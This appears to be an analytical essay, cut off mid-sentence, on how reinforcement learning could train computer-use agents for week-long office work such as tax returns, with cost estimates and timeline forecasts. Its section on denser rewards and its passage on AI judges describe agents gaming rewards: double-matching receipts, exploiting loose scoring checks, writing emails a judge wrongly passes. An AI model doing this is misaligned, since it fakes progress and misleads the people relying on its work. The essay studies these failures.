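A language model first learns by predicting text one token at a time, with a correction after each one. It can learn from the internet what an invoice is and where a billing page usually has its download button, but the internet contains few records of someone fetching an invoice. Developers use reinforcement learning for skills like this. The model attempts a task, a program scores the result, and the training software adjusts the model to make the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely.

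Suppose the task is to save the March invoice. In one attempt, the model checks the month before downloading and gets a reward of 1. In another, it downloads February's invoice and gets 0. After many such attempts, the model checks the month more often without being told to.

The reward becomes sparser as the task gets longer. *Qwen-CUA* (Qwen Team and XLANG Lab, 2026) describes a model that receives only screenshots as input and acts only through the mouse and keyboard. It produced about 245,000 tokens of reasoning and actions per task on *OSWorld 2.0*. A model learning to predict that much text would get a correction for each token, while a pass-or-fail score gives one signal for the whole attempt.

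### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, and can't recover from an error. Its chance of completing a task with n steps is 0.99ⁿ. Over 30 steps, about the average in the original OSWorld, that is 74%. Over 318 steps, the average for Claude Opus 4.7 on *OSWorld 2.0* with one action per step, it is 4%. Over 3,000 steps, the agent would succeed about once in 12 trillion attempts. A 40-hour job would take roughly 8,000 steps at Opus 4.7's pace.

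To succeed in half its attempts, the agent would have to get 99.8% of the steps right on the 318-step task and 99.98% on the 3,000-step task.

This calculation is too pessimistic because real agents can recover from some errors, such as opening the wrong folder. If an agent repaired nine out of ten errors, only 0.1% of its steps would leave a lasting error, and its chance of completing 318 steps would rise from 4% to 73%. Learning to notice and repair errors can therefore help as much as making far fewer of them. Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% of the tasks in this mode.

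These odds also determine how much an agent can learn from practice, because many recent training methods score an attempt by comparing it with other attempts at the same task. The *Qwen-CUA* team runs 16 rollouts from the same starting point and calculates an "advantage" for each:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + δ)

Here rᵢ is the reward for rollout i, r̄ is the group's average reward, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and δ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes the choices in a rollout more likely if the rollout's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

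If one of the 16 rollouts succeeds, the average reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.242. The successful rollout's advantage is about 3.9, and each failure's is about −0.26. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the 16 long attempts.

At a 4% success rate, about half of the groups contain no success (0.96¹⁶ is 52%). The table shows how the share of wasted groups changes with task length and the agent's accuracy, again assuming pass-or-fail rewards and independent steps.

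| Steps | Success rate at 99% per step | Groups with no signal | Success rate at 99.9% per step | Groups with no signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 74% | 1% | 97% | 62% |
| 318 | 4% | 51% | 73% | 1% |
| 3,000 | almost 0% | almost 100% | 5% | 44% |

An agent that gets 99% of steps right can learn from the 30-step task but will almost never learn from the 3,000-step one. At 99.9%, the short task is too easy to teach it much, and the long one becomes worth attempting. Sparse reward therefore delays training on long tasks until the agent is good at shorter ones, but doesn't make it impossible.

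### Which step deserves the credit?

Even when rollouts earn different rewards, the rewards don't show which steps made the difference. Suppose an agent filing a tax claim enters the wrong amount at step 40 and does the next 278 steps perfectly. The claim fails, and because *Qwen-CUA* gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, training discourages the good steps along with the bad one. Training also reinforces any pointless clicks in a successful rollout.

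This is called the credit assignment problem. With enough attempts, the errors average out. Checking the month appears more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, so training reinforces it overall. But a longer attempt has more steps that could have affected the result and still gets only one score, so the model needs more attempts to learn which steps helped.

Long rollouts also exceed what a model can process at once in training. *Qwen-CUA* cuts each one into overlapping slices, replaces old screenshots with short placeholders, and gives every slice the final reward. The model can then learn from steps late in the task, but the reward still doesn't identify which steps mattered.

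ByteDance had the same difficulty with its own agent. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) lists sparse rewards, unstable training and credit assignment among the reasons reinforcement learning had been hard to extend beyond short demonstrations.

### What a training pass costs

Agents practice on working computers, which the training system has to reset before each new round. In *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (2026), this took 5–10 minutes per training step and left expensive graphics processors (GPUs) idle. The researchers began preparing the next set of machines while the model was still updating, and scored each attempt at a task as soon as it finished. These and other changes made training three to five times faster.

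Once the machines are ready, running the model probably takes most of the time. For one model doing office tasks, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured about three minutes of tool use per task, roughly 12% of the total time. The rest depended mainly on how much the model wrote, how many turns it took and how fast it ran.

The *OSWorld 2.0* results allow a rough estimate of the price of training. If one training pass uses 128 tasks with 16 rollouts each, as in the Qwen team's setup, it needs 2,048 rollouts. If each rollout costs as much as a test attempt did in June 2026, one pass would cost about $52,000 at GPT-5.5's $25.50 per attempt, or about $148,000 at Claude Opus 4.8's $72.40, excluding the cost of updating the model. A thousand passes would cost between $52 million and $148 million.

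The Qwen team's run cost far less than the first estimate. Its thousand passes took about five days on 512 Nvidia H200 GPUs, or 61,440 GPU-hours. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, the run cost about $184,000, or $184 per pass and 9 cents per rollout. That excludes the separate machines that ran up to 2,000 desktops at a time. The first estimate used the prices customers pay, which can be well above the cost of running a model. The Qwen team also ended every rollout after at most 100 turns.

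If cost rises in proportion to length, a week-long task of 40 hours would cost 25 times as much as the median *OSWorld 2.0* task. At GPT-5.5's June price, a thousand passes would cost about $1.3 billion. Scaling up the Qwen run's costs in the same way gives at least $15 million, because an 8,000-step rollout is at least 80 times as long as the rollouts in that run. A large AI company could easily afford the lower figure.

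Time may be a harder limit than computing power, because more GPUs allow more rollouts at once but don't make a single rollout finish sooner. If a rollout takes too long, the model has changed by the time the result arrives, and it learns from an outdated version's behaviour. *Qwen-CUA* limits this lag to four optimisation steps. Suppose each training pass counts as one step, so that at most four passes can happen during a rollout. With rollouts of about 40 minutes, GPT-6 Astra's average in OpenAI's tests, a thousand passes would take at least a week. With rollouts of 8 hours, the length of a week-long task at five times human speed, they would take at least 83 days.

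### Scoring a well-judged email

Programs can score much of a tax agent's work, such as whether an invoice is in the right folder and whether the totals match the bank statement. An email asking a supplier for a missing invoice is harder to score. A program can check the recipient and the invoice number, but it can't easily check whether the tone will annoy a supplier the owner has known for years. The best evidence is whether the invoice arrives, which may take days and depends partly on the supplier.

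One solution is to have another AI model judge the result. In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) give a judge the instruction and the final screenshot and ask it whether the agent completed the task. They treat the answer as a noisy measurement and correct the reward for the judge's errors.

Trainers commonly correct for the judge's errors by adjusting the rewards. Suppose the judge passes 90% of good emails and 10% of bad ones. The trainer gives a reward of 1.125 for each pass and −0.125 for each fail. Good emails then get an average reward of 1 and bad ones get an average of 0, as they would with a perfect judge. But this works only while the error rates stay the same, and during training the agent may learn which bad emails the judge tends to pass and write more of them.

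Researchers disagree about how serious this problem is. *CUA-Gym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) avoids AI judges during training because earlier work had found that the judges' false passes made training unstable. Two months later, *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported that an AI judge matched or beat rewards from hand-written rules. Its system condenses the record of an attempt, then repeatedly looks for evidence and analyses it before giving a verdict. This is good evidence that a careful judge can train an agent, but only for tasks where such rules exist for comparison, which leaves out tasks like writing a good email.

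### Early success on short phone tasks

Reinforcement learning for this kind of work was already producing large gains a year before Patel's essay. *DigiRL* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) trained a small model to operate Android phones. A typical task was to go to an online shop, search for a product and select the first result. The model completed 17.7% of the tasks when it had learned only from recorded human demonstrations, and 67.2% after reinforcement learning.

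The only reward was a 1 or a 0 at the end, given by an AI judge that disagreed with people 2.8% of the time. The researchers therefore trained a second estimator to predict the chance of success from each screen. If a tap raised that chance from 30% to 60%, the tap deserved credit even if the agent failed later. They also used a curriculum that chose the tasks the agent could currently learn most from. An earlier method, which had the agent imitate its own successful attempts, reached 57.8%, so most of the gain probably came from practice and a smaller part from these refinements.

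Websites and apps change, which is one reason to keep training an agent. When researchers stopped updating one agent, its success rate gradually fell over several days in June because of such changes. Demonstrations go out of date in the same way. An agent that has only copied correct actions may also be unable to recover after making a mistake.

### Making up for missing records

The shortage of recorded computer work that Patel described affects even well-documented jobs. A finished tax return doesn't show how the accountant found the receipts, which supplier's website crashed, or why one payment counted as private. Without any experience of this kind of work, an agent may never succeed often enough for reinforcement learning to begin.

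The most direct remedy is to record people working. For the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report*, ByteDance installed recording software on annotators' own computers and asked them to think aloud as they worked, because reconstructing their reasons afterwards had proved nearly impossible in an earlier trial. Experts demonstrated complex tasks, while beginners worked out unfamiliar ones by trial and error, which gave the model examples of recovering from mistakes.

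ByteDance then used the model to produce more of its own training material. It put the best attempts into the next round of focused training and the weaker ones into an earlier, broader stage. UI-TARS-2 reached 47.5% on OSWorld. OpenCUA, an open project based on recorded human demonstrations, reached 34.8% with a 32-billion-parameter model and 45.0% with a 72-billion-parameter one, according to the comparison by Wang and colleagues. Demonstrations can therefore make an agent fairly capable, but they are expensive to collect.

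Videos are a much cheaper source of training data. *VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) turned 39,000 YouTube tutorials into training examples. A video shows a menu opening but doesn't record the click that opened it, so the researchers trained a model to infer each action from the change on the screen. A second model then wrote a short explanation of each action. This produced 1.52 million steps, or about 26 billion tokens, compared with the trillions that large language models learn from.

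A model trained only on the cleaner human demonstrations completed 9.3% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified. A model that had first learned from the videos completed 15.8%, partly because it used more computation at test time. The videos averaged 39 steps each, so they were better suited to showing how software works than how to keep a long job organised.

### Generated practice software

To practice a task, an agent needs an instruction, a computer in the right starting state and a way to score the result. According to Wang and colleagues, an expert needs hours to create all three by hand for one task. They used coding agents instead and produced 32,112 tasks in 110 environments, 94 of which imitate web applications. The same imitation email program can start with an empty inbox for one task and a backlog of messages for another.

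The researchers trained two models on about a third of these tasks. On OSWorld-Verified, the smaller model rose from 54.5% to 62.1% and the larger one from 62.2% to 72.6%. On WebArena, a test using websites outside the training, the smaller model gained only 3.7 points and the larger one 2.0.

The team also got better results by training the smaller model on more tasks. Of sets of roughly 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 tasks, the largest produced the best result, and its gains showed no sign of levelling off. In a separate comparison, spreading the same number of examples over 80 environments instead of 10 gave a modest further improvement. Training also taught the model to combine predictable actions, such as opening a menu and choosing a command, in a single turn. This shortened its attempts by 33–45%, so later practice took less compute.

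The practice software leaves out much of what makes real websites difficult, including logins, slow connections, limits on the number of requests and rare server errors. An agent that has practised on a perfectly reliable supplier portal may get stuck when a real one logs it out halfway through a download.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoftwareGym* that real desktop programs take a lot of work to set up for training, while browser-based imitations tend to be shallow. To make the imitations more varied, they built a system that generates new applications, tests them by operating the interface and repairs what doesn't work.

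*Qwen-CUA* combines many of these methods on a larger scale, with about 40,000 scored tasks, recordings of people doing longer workflows, and imitation websites alongside real desktop software. It completed 18.5% of the tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*, compared with 2.5% for Qwen3.7, the team's general model. Little of this gain came from the final five-day round of reinforcement learning, which raised the average score on the team's own validation tasks from 73.4% to a peak of 77.0%. By then, the model had learned from better demonstrations, which the team had refreshed after each earlier round.

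### Starting with tasks of the right length

*Qwen-CUA* also selects tasks by difficulty. Before each round of reinforcement learning, the model attempts every candidate task eight times, and the round uses only those it solves at least once but not every time. This avoids many of the groups that provide no training signal. It also removes most of the hardest tasks, because a task with a 4% success rate has only a 28% chance of being selected. Such a task can return in a later round, once the model has improved.

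The team builds longer tasks by joining several phases. Each phase ends in a state that a program can check and save, and the next phase starts from there. An agent could also use these saved states to practise a later phase without first completing the earlier ones. If an agent had 99% accuracy per step and could not recover from mistakes, it would complete a 320-step task only 4% of the time, but each of four 80-step phases 45% of the time. Almost every group of 16 attempts at a phase would then contain both successes and failures.

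An agent trained on separate phases may get good at each one without learning to connect them. In Chua's tests, agents did much worse on subtasks within a project than on the same subtasks alone. An agent that always starts from a correct list of receipts never learns to check its own list for mistakes. The Qwen team therefore also has the agent attempt the complete workflow.

### Rewards along the way

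Checkpoints can give the agent credit for the parts of a task it does well. On a tax return, it might get some credit for finding all twelve phone bills, some for matching them to bank payments and some for a correct total, instead of a single reward for finishing. Two failed attempts could then get different scores, so the agent could learn from a group of attempts even if none of them finished the job.

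*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) calculates how much it can help to reward a model for individual turns. Suppose a task has n parts and the model gets each one right with probability p. If it earns a reward only for getting everything right, the strength of the training signal relative to the noise falls in proportion to p^(n/2). With p at 90%, going from 10 parts to 40 weakens it about fivefold, and making up the difference by averaging over more rollouts would take about 24 times as many. Rewarding individual turns avoids this decline, and in experiments with arithmetic and matrix puzzles, its advantage grew quickly with the length of the task. Some office work doesn't divide into parts as neatly as these puzzles do.

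Other methods try to find the useful steps without fixed checkpoints. *Learn How to Act from Your Own Interactions* (2026) describes a model called ProgRM that estimates how much of the task is complete after each step, so the agent earns a reward for progress. Another method stores successful attempts so the agent can learn from them again, which is especially useful when successes are rare. *SERO* (2026) saves the state of a simulated environment at each step. Training can then return to one decision and continue from that point, which tests more directly whether the decision mattered.

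*T1* (2026) applies dense rewards to much longer tasks, some of which take more than 300 tool calls. Its 122-billion-parameter agent operates a computer through text commands. A program runs several separate tests on the result, so the agent can get partial credit. Rollouts of this length show that training on hours-long work is possible in principle, although a text-command agent can do more in one call than a mouse-and-keyboard agent can in one click.

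### The price of denser rewards

Every extra reward gives an agent another way to earn credit without doing the job, which is called reward hacking. A tax agent that earns a point for each matched receipt may match the same receipt to two payments. If it earns a point for each supplier it contacts, it may email suppliers who owe nothing. Its scores then rise during training even though the tax return gets worse.

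*OSWorld 2.0* checked its own test for this kind of loophole. For example, a task might ask for the shortest walking route through several places, but if the scoring program checked only the places, an agent could get full credit for a driving route. An occasional loophole distorts a test result only slightly, but in training the agent repeats whatever earned the reward, so it can learn to exploit the same loophole regularly.

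Wang and colleagues try to prevent this by dividing the work between two AI agents. One builds the starting state and an example of the finished task, and the other writes the scoring program without seeing how the first completed the task. If a single agent did both, its scoring program would tend to check for the agent's own method instead of the result the user wanted. Other models then review the task, and an agent attempts it.

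The researchers warn that even with these precautions, a check may be too loose, and that scoring only the final state can't distinguish a careful edit from a destructive series of actions that leaves the same result. An agent could delete the owner's expense records, retype them and get full marks. Choosing better intermediate rewards is also hard. The *T1* team tried two ways of adjusting its rewards to guide the agent, and both failed.

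When training an agent to prepare tax returns, the trainer can reduce the risk of rewarding faked work by comparing separate records. An invented receipt may pass a check that every payment has a document, but it won't match the supplier's own invoice. Reserving a large part of the reward for a complete and correct return would also give the agent less to gain from collecting easy points.

### How much carries over from coding?

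Agents can learn some of the same skills more easily from coding. A program can test code automatically, and a software agent has to plan, keep track of changes and repair errors over many steps. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* describes substantial transfer from general reinforcement learning to agent tasks. It also reports that its methods for training screen agents worked for software engineering.

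An agent that can write code can also skip much of the screen work. If the cost difference in training is the same as in Artificial Analysis's office tests, one screen-based rollout would cost as much as two or three code-based ones.

But an agent also has to learn when to use code. *Qwen-CUA* tested this on MyPCBench, a set of tasks on a simulated personal computer with its own files and accounts. When the model could also run text commands, its average attempt fell from 63.6 turns to 49.1, but the share of tasks it completed perfectly also fell, from 58.7% to 55.1%. For the older Qwen3.7, that share fell by almost ten points. The paper suggests that further training can fix this, because the models often switched to or from text commands at the wrong time.

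### How Patel's objections have held up

Agents seem to need less full-length practice than Patel thought, though he was right that long rollouts are expensive. The Qwen team capped each training attempt at 100 turns, yet the resulting model completed 18.5% of the tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*, where it averaged 219 turns. Recordings of people doing longer workflows probably helped. If skills carry over from shorter tasks in this way, a lab may be able to train an agent to complete a week of work without running thousands of week-long attempts.

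His point about data was also correct in 2025, when UI-TARS-2's developers described the same shortage. But in his essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he had allowed that models might write their own practice software. Generated tasks have since produced large gains, even though they number in the tens of thousands rather than the millions of toy programs he imagined.

The objection about sparse reward is strongest for work that nobody can score until the end. Tax preparation is easier to score along the way than most office work, because totals must agree, payments should have receipts, and the return can be compared with last year's. Training can reward an agent for passing each of these checks. It is harder to check whether a restaurant bill was a business expense, so an agent could practise for a long time on wrong answers.

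Patel's last objection was that even simple training ideas take years to get working, and the history of computer-use agents supports him. In June 2024, Bai and colleagues were already using a reward at the end of each attempt, an AI judge and a curriculum on short phone tasks. The *Qwen-CUA* report appeared 26 months later and describes using end-of-attempt rewards and selecting tasks by difficulty for much longer tasks. In between, researchers had to generate the tasks, run thousands of computers at once and keep the training of very large models stable.

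That is close to the two years Patel counted from GPT-4 to o1. But work on computer use began a year before he wrote, so a delay of the same length would end in mid-2026, when the best agents were completing about a fifth of the tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*. His argument explains why agents were still poor in 2025 better than it supports a wait until 2028.

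## Is the GPT-2 to GPT-4 interval a fair guide?

Patel's other argument for 2028 is an analogy with the history of language models. In his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he placed computer use in "the GPT 2 era" and wrote that preparing a small business's taxes would be to computer use what GPT-4 was to language. OpenAI took about four years to get from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The analogy is reasonable as a rough guess, but it supports 2029 as well as 2028. Language models also improved between 2019 and 2023 for different reasons than computer-use agents do now.

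### Counting the months

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and GPT-4 in March 2023, 49 months later. Patel published his essay on 2 June 2025. If computer use was at the GPT-2 stage that month and advanced at the same pace, an agent would be able to do the tax return in July 2029, after the year he named.

The GPT-2 stage could also have begun earlier. *Computer-use agents seem like a dead end* (Lee, 2025) dates Anthropic's first computer-use agent to October 2024. Counting from then gives November 2028, which is only eight months earlier, but the difference decides whether Patel's year is right.

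The length of the interval is also debatable. OpenAI at first released only a much smaller version of GPT-2 because it feared misuse, and didn't release the full model until November 2019. If we count from that release, the interval is 40 months.

| Computer use at the GPT-2 stage from | Tax return after 49 months | Tax return after 40 months |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | November 2028 | February 2028 |
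| June 2025 | July 2029 | October 2028 |

Three of the four dates fall in 2028, so Patel's year is defensible. But he gave the interval as four years and wrote in mid-2025, which would put the date in mid-2029. He must have counted from an earlier date, rounded down, or expected computer use to improve slightly faster than language had.

### What changed between the three models

GPT-3 came between the two, in May 2020. The table compares the models' parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), training text, and training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps.

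| | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | February 2019 | May 2020 | March 2023 |
| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 175 billion | undisclosed |
| Training text | 40 gigabytes | 570 gigabytes | undisclosed |
| Training compute | 2 × 10²¹ FLOP | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The text sizes come from *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), and GPT-3's compute comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). Epoch AI estimated the other two compute figures.

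The models became much more useful over the same period. GPT-2 could write a coherent page, but OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports that it took a few tries to get a good one. On familiar topics about half the samples were reasonable, and the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, with no further training. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that it answered 64.3% of questions in a trivia test without examples and 71.2% with them. People also had difficulty telling its news articles from those written by humans. Patel called the model "super cool, but not that practically useful".

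According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom 10%. The difference was smaller in ordinary use. People who compared the two models' answers without knowing which was which preferred GPT-4's on 70.2% of prompts.

### A pace that was partly a one-off

Training compute rose about 10,000-fold between GPT-2 and GPT-4, but unevenly. It grew about 150-fold in the 15 months before GPT-3 (more than fiftyfold a year) and about 67-fold in the 34 months after (about 4.4-fold a year). Epoch AI explains that language models at first used far less compute than the largest AI systems of the time and caught up around mid-2020. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as that of the largest systems, about four or five times a year.

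At that slower rate, another 10,000-fold increase would take roughly six or seven years. Epoch AI expects that by 2030, seven years after GPT-4, it will be feasible to train a model that exceeds GPT-4 by as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2. If computer use needs an increase of that size in total training compute, the wait is likely to be longer than Patel expected.

But computer use may go through a catch-up period of its own. Agents learn much of the skill in post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, and until recently developers used very little compute for this stage. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says they usually used 100 times as much for the earlier stage. It also cites an estimate that post-training compute for reasoning could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, a 10,000-fold increase would take 16 months, though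 Epoch AI expected such growth to last little more than a year before post-training took up most of the compute budget.

So the same increase takes 16 months or nearly seven years, depending on which kind of compute matters. Patel's figure of four years lies between the two, but the compute figures give no reason to prefer it. It is also unclear whether computer use needs a 10,000-fold increase in anything.

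### Reasons for a longer wait

Patel named three handicaps: scarce data, sparse reward and unfamiliar actions. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, while *VideoAgentTrek* extracted 26 billion tokens of computer use from YouTube tutorials, less than a tenth as many. This gap may narrow as people use agents more. In the essay *Computer Use*, Yu Su argues that agents are the most promising source of the next internet-sized body of training data. Sparse reward remains a problem for work that nobody can score until the end, but the best models have largely learned the unfamiliar actions.

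Language-model developers also had an advantage that Patel didn't mention, which was that they could partly predict what a larger model would achieve. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final error at predicting text from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. It fitted their results to the formula

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

where L is the error, C is the training compute, and c is the error that would remain however much compute the company used. A similar method predicted GPT-4's success on most of a set of short programming problems. OpenAI could therefore judge whether a very expensive training run was likely to pay off, although the *GPT-4 Technical Report* warns that some abilities remain hard to predict. Forecasters of computer use have no comparable formula linking compute to finished tax returns.

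### Reasons for a shorter wait

GPT-2 had to learn language almost from scratch, but the first computer-use agents were built on models that could already read an invoice and explain a tax deduction. Lee notes that Operator, which OpenAI introduced in January 2025, originally ran on GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o's training compute was 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 19,000 times GPT-2's. Operator resembled GPT-2 in reliability, but its underlying model knew much more.

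AI companies also have far more money. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. Some of that pays for serving customers, so research computing may not have grown as fast. More researchers work on AI too, but their number was already rising between GPT-2 and GPT-4. OpenAI's original GPT-2 announcement had seven authors, and the GPT-3 paper had 31.

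The largest difference may be help from AI itself. Latent Space reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, regards GPT-6 Astra as the automated research intern he had wanted. He is judging his own company's product, but AI agents already do some computer-use research. *Screen2Bench* (2026) describes a team of agents that watch recordings of people using software, rebuild the interfaces and write test tasks for them. Separate agents compare each copy with the recording and check that the scoring program can distinguish correct results from incorrect ones. Researchers would otherwise do much of this by hand.

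In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic 1.7-fold. The 49-month interval left a wait of 23 to 31 months from December 2026, depending on the starting point. If the same speed-up applied to computer use and stayed constant, the wait would shrink to roughly 13 to 18 months, and the tax return would come in the first half of 2028.

Patel thought the advantages and handicaps "might even out", which was a fair guess in 2025. By late 2026 the advantages looked stronger, because two of the three handicaps he named had weakened and companies had more compute and more help from AI.

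### Which stage do the agents of late 2026 resemble?

GPT-3 came 15 months after GPT-2, so on the same schedule computer use should have reached its own GPT-3 stage in January or September 2026. December 2026 would correspond to a date between August 2020 and April 2021, about two years or more before GPT-4.

The test results fit all three stages:

- **GPT-2:** In Chua's tests, no agent finished any of the 32 everyday projects.
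- **GPT-3:** GPT-6 Astra earned a partial score of 72.6% on the *OSWorld 2.0* tasks that OpenAI used, so it did much of the work but often left something wrong or unfinished.
- **GPT-4:** The best models scored 98% on short office tasks in the test by Artificial Analysis.

These results don't conflict, because the tasks differ greatly in length. An agent can be excellent at ten-minute tasks and unreliable at week-long ones, so the stage computer use has reached depends on the task.

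GPT-4 was uneven too. It did better than about 90% of test takers on a simulated bar exam but ranked below the 5th percentile in programming contests, and OpenAI warned users to take great care where reliability mattered. Few owners would have let a system with GPT-4's error rate file a tax return unsupervised. If "GPT-4 for computer use" means strong results on short tests but frequent mistakes in real work, the best agents had arguably reached it by December 2026, and they still couldn't do the taxes. The job may therefore require a more reliable agent than Patel's analogy suggests.

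### Could "GPT-2 era" turn out to be wrong?

Other observers gave the same products very different labels. Lee called computer-use agents a likely dead end in the same month that Patel compared them to GPT-2. Leon Furze, an education consultant, had written in October 2024 that Anthropic's agent would be the next "ChatGPT moment" for education. He meant the effect on the public and wasn't forecasting taxes, but if his label were read as a date, it would have put the tax return in early 2025, because ChatGPT appeared less than four months before GPT-4. In *Computer Using AI is Solved* (September 2026), Furze conceded that it had "taken a little while" but judged the problem mostly solved.

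If "GPT-2 era" means only that a product is impressive but not yet dependable, the label describes how useful someone finds the agents today, and no later result can refute it. To turn it into a forecast, one has to choose a measure and say what score marks each stage.

One possible measure is a model's score as a fraction of people's. OpenAI tested GPT-2 on LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. It got 63% right, about two-thirds of the human score of more than 95%. Claude Sonnet 4's OSWorld score in July 2025 was about three-fifths of the students' score, so by this measure Patel's label was about right when he chose it. But screen-only agents passed the students' score in April 2026, only ten months after his essay, so progress on short tasks was much faster than the analogy implied.

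Patel's bet that agents won't dependably complete week-long projects in 2026 or 2027 is a firmer prediction, because one agent that did so in 2027 would prove him wrong. It had held up as of December 2026, but this does little to support the analogy, because forecasters who don't expect agents to manage such projects until the 2030s would have predicted the same failures.

### How much one interval can tell

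If the transitions in language and in computer use are similar enough to treat as two examples of the same process, then with no further information, the second is equally likely to take more or less time than the first. One past interval therefore supports an even bet like Patel's, but it doesn't show how far off the estimated date could be.

Estimating how long the second transition will take requires an assumption about how much such transitions vary. One possible assumption is that about two-thirds of them take between half and twice the typical time (a lognormal distribution). If the only evidence about the typical time is that the first transition took 49 months, there is then an 80% chance that the second will take between 14 months and 14 years. Counting from June 2025, it would end between August 2026 and late 2039.

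The time that has already passed also matters. If no agent could do the job by early December 2026, as the tests on whole projects suggest, the same assumptions give about a 35% chance of success by the end of 2028, whether one counts from October 2024 or June 2025. The historical interval alone therefore no longer justifies even odds of success by then. The 35% figure isn't a good forecast by itself, because it ignores everything known about how fast agents are improving.

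OpenAI's later models give another reason for caution. Its training compute had grown about a hundredfold with each numbered generation, but Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5 because improving post-training gave better returns. Extending the earlier pattern would have produced a wrong forecast for GPT-5.

The GPT-2 to GPT-4 interval is a modest reason to expect the wait for such agents to last years rather than decades. It isn't precise enough to distinguish 2027 from 2030, and a few months of measured progress on long tasks should carry more weight than the interval.

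## Do trends on software tasks carry over to a week of office work?

The longest record of measured progress comes from METR, which tracks the length of software tasks that AI models can complete. If the trend of late 2026 continues, by early 2027 the best models will have an even chance of completing a 40-hour software task. Office work on a computer appears to lag one to two years behind. Models would then have an even chance of completing a week of office work in 2028 if progress stays fast, or in 2029 or 2030 if it returns to its older pace. An agent that an owner could rely on would come later.

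### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays skilled professionals to do its tasks and times them. A typical task is to write a particular function or train a program to classify data, and a scoring program checks whether the result is right. About four people usually attempt each task (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). METR uses the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the task's length. For the 29% of tasks without usable times, it uses an expert's estimate.

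The AI model then attempts each task about six times, with the same instructions. METR checks the attempts for cheating and fits a curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β (log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%. On the software tasks, β averages roughly 0.6, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Each doubling of a task's length therefore multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A model with a one-hour horizon would complete about 65% of half-hour tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks.

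METR plots each model's horizon against its release date to find the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put GPT-4 at about 4 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. The doubling time was about seven months from 2019 to 2025, but 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for models released since 2024.

### Twenty-seven hours

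By spring 2026, METR's software tasks were nearly too short to measure the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the interval is wide because the test had few very long tasks and many of their lengths were guesses. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. In May it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

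METR's November update added much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. The increase from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour in February 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 implies a doubling every 4.4 months, but the one-hour and 27-hour figures come from different sets of tasks.

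A 27-hour horizon is about two-thirds of a 40-hour work week, and a model with that horizon still fails half of 27-hour tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) goes further than this result, citing a report that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week.

Models did worse where the work needed judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding whether a restaurant bill is a business expense takes much less judgement than either task.

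### When the trend reaches 40 hours

A horizon of 40 hours is 0.57 doublings above 27 hours, because log₂(40/27) = 0.57. At 3.6 months per doubling, the best models would reach 40 hours about two months after the November report, in January 2027. At the older pace of seven months per doubling, they would reach it in March. Reaching 40 hours will itself change little, because on METR's curve, with β at 0.6, a model with a 27-hour horizon already completes about 42% of 40-hour software tasks.

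Few owners would hand over their taxes at even odds. A simple way to estimate when agents will be more reliable comes from Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*. Toby Ord, of the University of Oxford, found that a constant hazard fitted METR's early results well. In this model, the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Its chance of completing a task of length t is

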